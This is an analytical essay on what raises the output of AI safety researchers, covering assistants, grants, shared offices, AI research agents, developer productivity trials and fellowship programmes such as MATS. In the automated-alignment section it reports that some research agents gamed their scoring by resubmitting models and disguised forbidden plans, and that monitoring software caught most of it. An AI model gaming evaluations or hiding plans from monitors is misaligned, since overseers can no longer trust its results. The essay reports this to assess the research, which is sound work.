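Nobody seems to have measured how much a personal assistant adds to existential-risk research. If a researcher spends 8 hours of a 40-hour week on travel, invoices and scheduling, an assistant who takes over 6 of those hours raises her research time from 32 hours to 38, or by almost 19%. One assistant could do this for six researchers, adding 36 hours of research a week, slightly more than the 32 that one researcher does without help. The gain would shrink if explaining the tasks took long or if the researchers filled the free hours with more meetings. Still, assistants are easier to justify than research managers, because a good assistant need not be someone who could have been a good researcher.

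Grants free up time by letting people leave other work or put off finding it. Marius Hobbhahn began AI safety research in 2022, alongside his PhD, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that grants settled his doubts about whether the move was financially responsible, and that having someone bet money on him was motivating.

A grant adds research time only if the recipient would otherwise have spent that time on something else. After its summer 2023 programme, MATS asked alumni what stipend they would have needed to take part. About 35% said they would have come without one, so by their own account the stipend added none of their research time. The rest said they would have accepted $21.79 an hour on average, well below the $40 an hour fellows had received that summer. MATS cut the rate to $30 for the winter, which let it take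 about 18 more fellows.

The alumni answered with hindsight, and the survey could not include anyone who stayed away because the stipend was too low. MATS had heard of one person whom the lower rate put off. The survey is still fairly good evidence that the stipend was higher than most fellows needed. It does not show how much more research a grant produces. Comparing funded applicants with people who narrowly missed a grant would test that better.

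### Offices, conferences and finding collaborators

Several organisations run shared offices for AI safety researchers, including Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). In winter 2023–24 MATS used Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley, where many fellows lived and worked. A shared office can save researchers time by providing meals, desks and equipment. It can also help them get quick criticism of their ideas and meet future co-authors. One MATS fellow said colleagues constantly told each other which approaches would fail and what to read, and guessed that this improved the process by perhaps a factor of three.

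An office that is good for meeting people may be bad for concentrating. One mentor got less done at Lighthaven than at Constellation, probably because people kept interrupting in the public areas. Another found Lighthaven "good for informal interactions; not great for work." Fellows rated the office a significant part of the programme's value, but no more significant than the more ordinary offices of earlier cohorts, and for many of them it was the first office they had worked in. Fellows could come and go as they liked at LISA during the 2024 extension. Of those who had signed up, 58% came regularly and 17% hardly ever came.

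The main benefit of an office may well be the other people in it. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 82% of alumni called their peers either the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. The median fellow in winter 2023–24 gained five professional contacts and five potential collaborators. Remote fellows gained fewer, but only five people were remote throughout, and they may have differed from the others in many ways. MATS asked how many people fellows could work with, and these potential collaborators add to research only if they and the fellows start projects together.

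Stronger evidence that meetings create collaborations comes from other sciences. In a field experiment at Harvard Medical School, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned researchers interested in a grant to rooms where they met to share ideas. Pairs who had been in the same room were more likely to apply for a grant together, because a short meeting had made it easier to find a partner. However, the experiment measured joint applications, and many of those lead to no research.

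Christian Catalini studied laboratories at a Paris university that had to move around campus during asbestos removal. They mostly went where there was empty space, so they did not simply choose neighbours they already liked. Laboratories that ended up close together became more likely to collaborate.

These results probably carry over best to newcomers and to people who work on different risks. A biosecurity researcher and an AI safety researcher may never meet unless someone arranges it, much like scientists from separate departments of a medical school. Two people who have worked on AI safety in Berkeley for five years have very likely met already, so a shared office would do little to help them find each other.

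Conferences also let researchers meet, but for a few days instead of all year. In 2012, a hurricane forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its meeting. Political scientists who would have attended together became less likely to write papers together, compared with similar pairs whose conferences went ahead. This finding applies reasonably well to existential-risk research, because its conferences also bring together people who live far apart. But it does not show whether the missing papers would have been better than those the same people wrote with someone else.

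Evidence from within the field is mostly about careers, not research output. In 2023, Asya Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving asked 329 people, most of them already working on catastrophic risks, to list the four biggest influences on their career. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 12% named the conferences EA Global or EAGx, 4% the online forum LessWrong and 3% the Effective Altruism Forum. These figures may be too high, because Coefficient Giving funds some of the organisations it asked about and found some respondents through them. The figures mostly reflect events between 2020 and 2022.

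Who comes to an event also matters. MATS fellows were disappointed by a lunch at FAR Labs, another shared office in Berkeley, because there were too many fellows for each researcher who worked there. A dinner with Constellation's researchers scored about a point higher than the previous cohort's dinner. MATS thought this was because it had moved the dinner to Constellation, where more of the researchers could come. As fellowships grow, events like these will get harder to arrange unless the number of established researchers grows as fast.

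Online forums are open to people who live far from any office. *Proximity Matters* (2024), which examines collaboration among AI researchers, cites earlier work in which being close in a professional network mainly helped collaborators who were far apart. If forums work the same way, they should help most in places without an office. But they are not a full substitute for meeting in person. Fellows in summer 2023 rated in-person seminars 0.9 points higher than remote ones on a ten-point scale, although the speakers differed and fellows chose which talks to attend.

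A good collaborator can make a researcher much more productive. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that the co-authors of eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly published less afterwards, and that the decline lasted. It seemed to depend more on how closely their subjects matched the dead scientist's than on whether they had worked in the same place, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas. In AI safety, a few well-known researchers mentor many newcomers, and could well have a similar effect on their output. But long-standing co-authors work together more closely than a fellow and a mentor who meet for half an hour a week, and research managers do not usually supply the ideas.

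### Better topics and less duplication

Researchers gain little by working faster on a question that someone else has already answered. Offices, forums and published research agendas can help them find out about existing work before they start. During the 2024 MATS extension, new fellows were building on an earlier fellow's project without knowing about that person. MATS later concluded that an introduction would have let them discuss the earlier work from the start. Research managers are well placed to make such introductions because they see many projects, but nobody has measured how much work these introductions save.

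MATS also tried to improve fellows' choice of topic through seven weekly discussions of questions such as how hard it is to make AI systems safe. One fellow estimated that each discussion took about half a day, including the reading. At four hours each, the four discussions the median fellow attended would take 16 hours, more than the 10 hours research management had saved. A discussion that moved someone from a useless project to a good one would be worth many times that. But a little over half of the fellows wanted fewer discussions, and MATS decided to make them optional.

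Shared agendas can also send too many people to the same subject. In winter 2023–24, 52% of the fellows' final presentations featured interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, and MATS said it wanted a more varied mix. MATS had about 60 fellows and estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers, so its choice of mentors affected what the whole field worked on.

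The mix of subjects had been in dispute since the previous cohort, when a third of projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of AI systems and a fifth involved a branch of interpretability. A reader of *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* suspected that these subjects were popular because they give quick, visible results, and thought their shares should perhaps be half as large. MATS replied that research that often tests its ideas against reality tends to have the highest expected value, and that it supported more speculative work too. It also said it had turned down only about two people who offered to be mentors. If so, choosing differently among the volunteers would not have made the mix much more varied, and MATS would have had to recruit mentors in neglected subjects.

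Some overlap is worth having, because a second team may succeed where the first fails. If each team has an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, adding a second team raises the chance of a solution from 30% to 51%, a gain of 21 percentage points. The second team would have a 30% chance of solving an equally important problem that nobody else was studying, so duplication reduces its expected value by about a third. The loss is larger if both teams use the same method and would fail for the same reason, which is a real danger when they share an office, a mentor and a reading list.

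## Do AI tools raise the output of existential-risk researchers?

Unlike a manager or an office, software can serve any number of researchers, so even a small gain for each of them would add up. McAleese counted about 600 people in technical AI safety in 2025. An engineer who gave up a year of her own research to build a tool for all of them would make up for the lost research if the tool raised their output by a sixth of one percent for a year. That gain doesn't count if somebody else would have built the tool anyway, though, and AI companies already sell general-purpose assistants that write code, search the literature and draft text.

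The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) runs an early tool made for this field. A systematic review begins with reading thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which publications are relevant. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) describes how 51 people shared this job and assessed 10,001 publications. A neural network assesses new publications every month, and people check its choices. They need to, because in an example from CSER's *Machine Learning* page the network marks 1,278 publications as relevant, but probably only about 307 are. Checking its choices is still quicker than reading everything, but nobody seems to have measured how much time it saves, and Shackelford and colleagues thought several challenges remained before systematic reviews could rely on such methods.

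### What AI agents can do at each stage

AI agents, which can search the web, write code and run programs on their own, now attempt whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper, co-written by two researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

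The agents searched the literature well enough to impress both graders, but the finished papers made little use of what the agents found. One paper cited 36 works where the human authors had cited 69, and the other cited 16 where the human authors had cited 52.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with. The agents then dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after tests on small or artificial datasets that could not have shown whether the hypotheses were right. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

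The agents did much better at coding and running experiments. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and needed human help with only one software bug. Nine of the researchers' 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

Both papers were poorly written. They exceeded the page limit, which would have disqualified them, and one had no figures in its main text, although the original had 15. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but listed fatal faults alongside trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and in fifteen rounds of revision their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Because both papers were bad, these results don't show whether an AI reviewer could recognise a good one.

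Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were grading an AI's work. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, though newer models may do better. The study tested agents working alone. A safety researcher who chooses the question herself and notices when an experiment is too small could still hand over most of the engineering, which might save her a lot of time.

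Agents also struggle to find new ideas when the goal is easy to measure. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors need about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. The agents could spend up to $10,000 per run, and the best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the agents' ideas usable in principle, but many weren't very original. Human contributors said most of their time had gone into ideas that failed, so a tool that tests ideas cheaply could help them even if it doesn't come up with any.

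### Automated alignment research

Agents have helped safety research most clearly where methods can be tested quickly and with little computing power. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten faults out of small AI models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (obeying a disguised harmful request). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, wrote up a method before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and received a score. It then tried again, with access to what the other four had found.

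The score came from three to five benchmarks for each fault. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

*share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)*

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is zero if any one fails to improve, so an agent could not win by doing well on a single test. The agents also could not see one of the benchmarks. On all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

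For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

Chen and colleagues stress that the humans had one attempt and saw no results. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 methods, whereas there were only about four human ideas per fault. If luck alone had determined the ranking, an agent would still have come first about 97% of the time on any one fault, and about 82% of the time on all seven. The comparison is therefore good evidence that agents can try many ideas cheaply, but poor evidence that they have better ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960,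 excluding GPU time, compared with $1,200 for one researcher paid $150 an hour for eight hours.

In a second, fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and both sets reached similar scores. The human suggestions added little, at least on this kind of problem.

Some agents cheated, and monitoring software flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly for resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. A few agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these became a reported result, but an agent that tried harder to avoid detection might have succeeded.

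In the last experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early Opus scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet had been optimising for that same audit, which probably raised the score. Two of the three authors were also working at Anthropic or on its fellowship, and the models were Anthropic's.

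All of this depended on people who had already decided what counts as a fault and built good tests for it. Training against only one benchmark produced methods that did not generalise. If agents take over the search for methods, researchers may do best to spend their time finding new faults and writing tests for them, so this result alone does not make newcomers unnecessary.

### Why studies of developers disagree

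Far more data exist on software developers, whose work overlaps with the coding that technical safety researchers do. eWeek's *Surprise* describes a METR trial from early 2025 in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster, according to Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*. Researchers who say that AI has doubled their output could be just as wrong.

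METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, but neither result rules out a slowdown of up to 9%. METR thinks the true gain was larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. The trial was therefore most likely to miss the people and tasks that would gain most from AI, and any later trial will have the same problem unless it pays people enough to work without AI.

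Surveys reach AI enthusiasts but rely on their opinions. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers, the median answer was that AI made their tasks three times as fast. The same people put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. These answers can be consistent, because someone who builds a dashboard in ten minutes with AI may save five hours on a task she would never have done by hand. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

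The closest thing to a measurement of people who do AI safety work also comes from METR's staff. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of seven employees using Claude Code, a coding agent, and had another AI model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without it. By these estimates, the work would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long, depending on the person. METR considers these figures a soft upper bound, because they leave out everything the employees did without AI and include tasks that were not worth doing by hand. In a sample from one employee, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time.

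AI tools also increase the amount of code written more than the amount of software released or used. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 people to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Coding activity rose by up to 180%, but projects rose by 50% and releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan. More new apps reached the big app stores, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total usage. A funder who counted lines of code at an AI safety organisation would probably overestimate its gains from AI tools in the same way.

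### How one slow stage limits the total gain

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and the researcher gets AI tools that speed up some stages more than others. The figures in the table are invented.

| Stage | Hours before | Speed-up | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Ideas and planning | 15 | none | 15 |
| Code | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Experiments | 20 | 1.25 | 16 |
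| Writing | 15 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Checking and review | 10 | none | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **1.61** | **62** |

If *f* is the share of the original time that a stage took and *s* is its speed-up, then

*total speed-up = 1 / (sum of f / s over all stages)*

Coding is five times as fast, but the whole project is only 1.61 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take 56 hours, a speed-up of 1.79. Halving the time for ideas and for checking would help more, cutting the total to 49.5 hours, a speed-up of 2.02.

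Checking may well get slower, because there is more to check. If it took 15 hours instead of 10, the total speed-up would drop to 1.49. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied over 700 software companies. After the companies introduced AI agents, the time from submitting a change to accepting it rose by 49%, but releases did not rise significantly, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) does not support the idea that using AI for the reviewing as well removes the extra burden.

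A company can also keep up by checking less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies one that had set its developers a "2x" mandate. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller proportion of changes, so the drop in human review seems to have done no visible harm. The same drop may be riskier in safety research, because faulty software often breaks in use, while a wrong conclusion about whether a model is safe could go unnoticed for years.

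The table assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, which is too strict if researchers can switch to projects that need more code and less of everything else. In an example from METR's transcript analysis, someone spends four hours a day coding with AI, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. She gets 20 hours' worth of work done in eight, or 2.5 times as much. But if her work always needs as many hours of meetings as the coding would take without AI, what used to take eight hours now takes five, a speed-up of only 1.6 times.

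Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tries to work out which case better fits Anthropic, where contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half their time and the mix of work were fixed, code output could at most have doubled, so Kwa rejects the strict bottleneck. He instead uses a standard economic formula in which research output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.83, times as much research. A rough correction for smaller gains on important code, and for the chance that AI writes longer code for the same job, lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5.

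This depends on the extra code being worth writing. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero is a strict bottleneck and one gives Kwa's square-root formula. In Kwa's model, a value of 0.25 would mean AI had made coding more than a hundred times as fast, though the comparison is rough because the two analyses divide up the work differently. Either Anthropic's researchers are very unlike the developers on GitHub, or much of the researchers' extra code has little value. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and Kwa accepts that it is somewhat plausible.

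### Does safety research gain more than AI development?

Tools that speed up AI safety research may also bring dangerous AI closer. Suppose such AI is ten years away at the old pace of progress. If AI development becomes twice as fast and safety research 1.6 times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in five years, and safety researchers complete only eight years' worth of work at the old pace before then, instead of ten. Research on food supply after a nuclear war does not have this problem, because doing it faster doesn't make the war happen sooner.

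The best estimate of the speed-up in AI development is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. In Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR regarded this as very weak evidence.

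The estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders also cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

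No comparable estimate for safety research seems to exist. One reason to expect a larger gain in safety research is that it may depend less than AI development on computing power, which coding agents do not supply. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of AI development grows with the speed-up in labour raised to the power 0.55. If researchers became 2.83 times as productive, AI development would then be only 1.77 times as fast. If safety research needed less computing power and its exponent were 0.8, the same productivity gain would make it 2.3 times as fast. But 0.8 is only an illustration, and many safety experiments also need a lot of computing power.

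There are also reasons to expect a smaller gain. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train. More serious faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on those than on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration include several it has not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so safety researchers elsewhere have to work with older ones.

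In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that people worried about existential risk should put more effort into speeding up particular AI applications. They propose tools for anticipating and planning for new dangers; tools for helping groups cooperate, such as automated negotiation between AI companies or countries; and tools for specific risks, including automated safety research. They argue that if safety research is automated early enough compared with AI development, safety techniques might keep up as AI systems become more complex.

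The proposal fits the evidence from Chen and colleagues fairly well. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build better coding agents but fewer to build tests for rare kinds of deception, so someone who builds such tests is more likely to add something that would not otherwise exist. The proposal works less well for general research tools, which AI developers can use just as easily.

The most serious objection is about quality. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could go wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Alignment research includes vague tasks that are hard for people to supervise, such as judging whether the evidence for a model's safety is good enough. Agents could make systematic errors on these tasks that neither they nor humans notice. A company might then release a dangerous model believing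 it was safe, in which case more research would have made things worse. The danger is smaller for the ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied, where fixed tests decided whether a method worked, but many of the most important judgements have no such test.

Formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs to show that a system meets a specification, might help with part of this. Dougherty (2025), in *forethought's new post is pretty GSAI pilled (not in those words)*, thought that Forethought's argument would support formal verification with only slight changes. A computer can check a proof of any length, which would reduce the work for human reviewers. But someone still has to write down precisely what the system must never do, and nobody yet knows how to do that for a fault like deception.

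## How do training programmes work, and how much of their graduates' success do they cause?

Training programmes try to bring more people into research. A newcomer to AI safety can now go through several in turn: an introductory course (BlueDot Impact), a technical bootcamp (ARENA), part-time research with a mentor (SPAR) and a full-time fellowship (MATS). Many people skip steps or take them in a different order. Eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA's latest bootcamp had come from AI safety work or another fellowship.

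### From a first course to a full-time fellowship

BlueDot Impact's courses introduce people to the subject. Students read set texts, do exercises and discuss them in a small group with a facilitator. The part-time technical course takes six weeks, so people can fit it around a job or a degree. Getting in was fairly easy in 2022, when BlueDot offered places to 342 of the 450 people who applied for its alignment course. BlueDot also gives grants to people who want to change careers afterwards.

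ARENA teaches the engineering that much technical safety research requires. It runs for five weeks in London, at the shared office of the London Initiative for Safe AI. The optional first week covers neural networks. Participants then spend one week on each of interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) and testing language models, and finish with a project of their own. They write code in pairs, which ARENA assigns using their daily feedback.

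ARENA received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 round. After a coding test and interviews, it started with 27 people, one of whom left early. (Its report gives the number of offers as both 30 and 35. The higher figure fits its statement that eight people could not come.) Participants rated their own skills out of ten before and after the course. The average rose from 3.7 to 6.4 in interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in testing language models. They thought learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks on average, so by their own estimate the course saved them about four and a half weeks. That is probably too low for some people, who would never have finished the material alone. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

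SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a three-month remote programme that lets people try research without leaving a job or a degree. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, participants choose to work 5 to 20 hours a week, while SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10. It looks for mentors about as experienced as a late PhD student or a MATS fellow, so it can draw on many more people than a programme that needs senior researchers. In spring 2026 SPAR offered more than 130 projects, including some in biosecurity for the first time. In autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied for one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied for six to ten. SPAR uses these figures to encourage people to apply for many projects. This is reasonable advice, but the keenest applicants probably also send the most applications, which may explain part of the gap.

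MATS is the most intensive of the four. Fellows work full time on a research project under a mentor, who may work at an AI company, a non-profit or a government institute. For its 12-week summer 2026 programme, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing power, as well as housing, meals, travel and a research manager. About three quarters of fellows continue for another six to twelve months with full funding. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, and its first autumn cohort began on 28 September 2026.

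### How well MATS can pick its fellows

An unsigned analysis of MATS (2026) application data, dated May 2026, describes how the summer fellows got in. Its author had access to applications and mentors' ratings and recommends changes for the next cohort, so it probably comes from inside MATS. About 2,200 people applied. They described their background and chose research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. A language model also graded the remaining applications. For experimental research the score was

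*score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills*

MATS multiplied the research part of an applicant's score by 0.85 if their experience was in an adjacent field and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. An excellent researcher from a distant field could lose up to a fifth of the maximum score this way. About 600 people reached the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors' groups and each group ranked its applicants. MATS made offers to about 120 people, or about 5.5% of all applicants, and put about 63 on a waiting list. In summer 2022, it had accepted 33% of applicants.

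It is hard to tell whether such a strict process finds the best researchers. In three earlier cohorts, MATS used a general programming test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that, 70% to 78% of the time, a randomly chosen applicant who got in had scored higher than a randomly chosen one who did not. But among fellows, the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in the three cohorts). The anonymous author concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight.

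That goes somewhat further than the data allow, because mentors rated only the people who got in. Suppose coding skill and research skill are unrelated, matter equally, and together account for half of the variation in performance. Coding skill then has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants. If a programme admits the top 10% of applicants by combined skill, the correlation among those admitted falls to 0.14, because anyone who got in with poor coding must be unusually good at research. The correlation in the three cohorts averages about −0.09, so the test is probably less useful than coding skill is in this example, though nobody knows how the applicants with low scores would have done.

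Other application data did a little better. In a table in MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, test scores, education, experience and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores together explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts respectively. The text beneath the table gives a share below 25% for every cohort, which contradicts two of those figures. The table probably overstates the predictive power, because each calculation included only 55 to 67 fellows and the later two apparently used nine predictors. Nine random predictors would explain about 14% of the variation among 67 people by chance. The usual correction for this lowers the figures to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%.

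Part of the problem may be the ratings. Mentors score fellows on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. According to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores. Fellows who are strong in one area may be strong in the others, but a mentor who likes a fellow may also rate everything highly.

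Publications depend less on one person's opinion. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* finds that application data predict which fellows later published about as well as the coding test predicted admission. It tests the predictions on the same fellows used to make them, which exaggerates their accuracy. In the two latest cohorts, the best predictor was a fellow's publication record before MATS. This makes it harder to credit the fellowship with later papers, since people who already publish tend to keep publishing.

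BlueDot has had similar trouble. After its March 2024 alignment course, it checked how it had rated the strongest participants when they applied. It had rated 20% of them "neutral", compared with 25% of all participants. Its *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* calls the process "far from accurate" and says that it probably turned away some good people.

### What graduates do next

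According to MATS's older figures, 61% of the fellows who stayed for the spring 2024 extension were working full time on AI safety within five months of finishing. Three quarters had published a paper, a forum post or a body of code. MATS also surveyed its alumni that year, and 46% responded. Of those respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme.

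By early 2026, 446 people had been through MATS, and MATS claimed in a call for applications that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded a start-up in the field. It did not explain there how it calculated either figure.

The 2025 survey of 123 alumni gives more detail but is less reliable than it looks. In its breakdown of 106 respondents by cohort, about 95% are at AI safety organisations and about 81% at leading AI companies. A safety researcher at Anthropic could fairly count as both, but for one cohort the figures are 94% and 100%, which would mean that almost every respondent was. The written summary puts the share at AI safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more. That range is more believable, and the table may well contain a coding error. (Whether people at those companies make AI safer is a separate dispute.)

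The summary also wrongly lists connections and a stronger CV as the benefits alumni most often credited to MATS, ahead of skill. In the table, skill comes first, narrowly ahead of a stronger CV. The order matters because greater skill adds to what the field can do, while a better CV or a mentor's reference may only change which applicant gets a job. The counts are too close, though, for MATS to tell which benefit is larger.

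Other programmes publish less. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) checked the public claims of 17 programmes, including policy fellowships such as Horizon. She is an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of them. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. BlueDot, for example, advertises that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months but does not define these roles or say how many graduates it counted. None of the 17 had published a comparison with people who did not take part.

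In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of 329 people, 60% put a programme or organisation it was funding among the top four influences on their careers, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%). Only six people named MATS, and five named the online course that later became BlueDot's. The survey mostly reflects 2020 to 2022, when both were new, so these counts are weak evidence about either programme today.

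Bergal's team found some respondents through capacity-building organisations, and those who knew who was running the survey may have thought first of things Coefficient Giving funds. The survey also reached only people who had entered the field or seemed likely to. Suppose five of a university group's 100 members go into AI safety, and four of them would have done so anyway. The survey would miss the other 95 members, and all five could honestly name the group as a major influence, although it caused only one of their careers.

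The stories behind the survey are more informative about how programmes help. Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance. He spent a year on three AI safety internships instead, and told Bergal that the first was useless in terms of impact and the third a bit of a mess. But the internships showed him that he had realistic job options in the field. Judging them by the research they produced would have missed this main effect. But Bergal chose the people she interviewed, and did not interview anyone who tried the same internships and left.

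### Why the outcomes do not show what the programmes caused

BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 course is useful because it separates people by whether they already wanted to work in AI safety. Of the 342 people admitted, 18 were already working in the field. By early 2024, 123 were. Of the additional 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot thought the course had helped these 85 get there sooner, and that most of the other 20 would not be in the field without it.

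By that estimate, the course caused up to 20 of the 123 careers, or about 16%, which is not far from the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot as a whole. The number could be higher, because some of the 85 might have given up without the course. It could also be lower, because the interest aroused by ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would probably have drawn some of the 20 into the field anyway. BlueDot could have learned more by also looking up the 108 people it turned away.

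MATS selects much more strictly, so its fellows would probably have done well by most measures without it. Before the winter 2023–24 programme, it asked fellows what they would most likely be doing if MATS did not exist. Some 37% expected to do alignment research anyway, including 24% who would have worked independently without a mentor, the most common answer, and 13% who would have had a mentor. These fellows may have gained only better supervision and some time. Another 21% would have been at a technology company that did not work on alignment, and 13% would have been taking classes. MATS may have given people in these two groups a career.

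These answers are guesses, and some people who planned to work alone would have run out of money or confidence. But they show how misleading the 80% figure could be. If 60% of a cohort of 120 would have ended up in AI safety regardless, MATS caused 24 careers that year, not 96. Thomas-Walters notes that roughly a third of alumni would have come without a stipend, and suggests that MATS may be reporting how well it selects people as the effect of the programme.

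Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied that its main goal is to speed people into AI safety careers, not to be the sole cause of them. He argued that if the strongest applicants had anywhere better to go, such as a full-time job at a safety organisation, they would presumably go there. This is a fair reason to think MATS is better for fellows than their alternatives, but it doesn't show how much better. In the 2024 survey, 10% of respondents said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

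Missing answers add to the uncertainty. Suppose 80% of the alumni who answer a survey work in AI safety, but only half of those who don't answer do. With a response rate of 46%, the share among all alumni would be 64%. MATS could avoid this problem by looking alumni up, since most researchers' jobs and papers are public.

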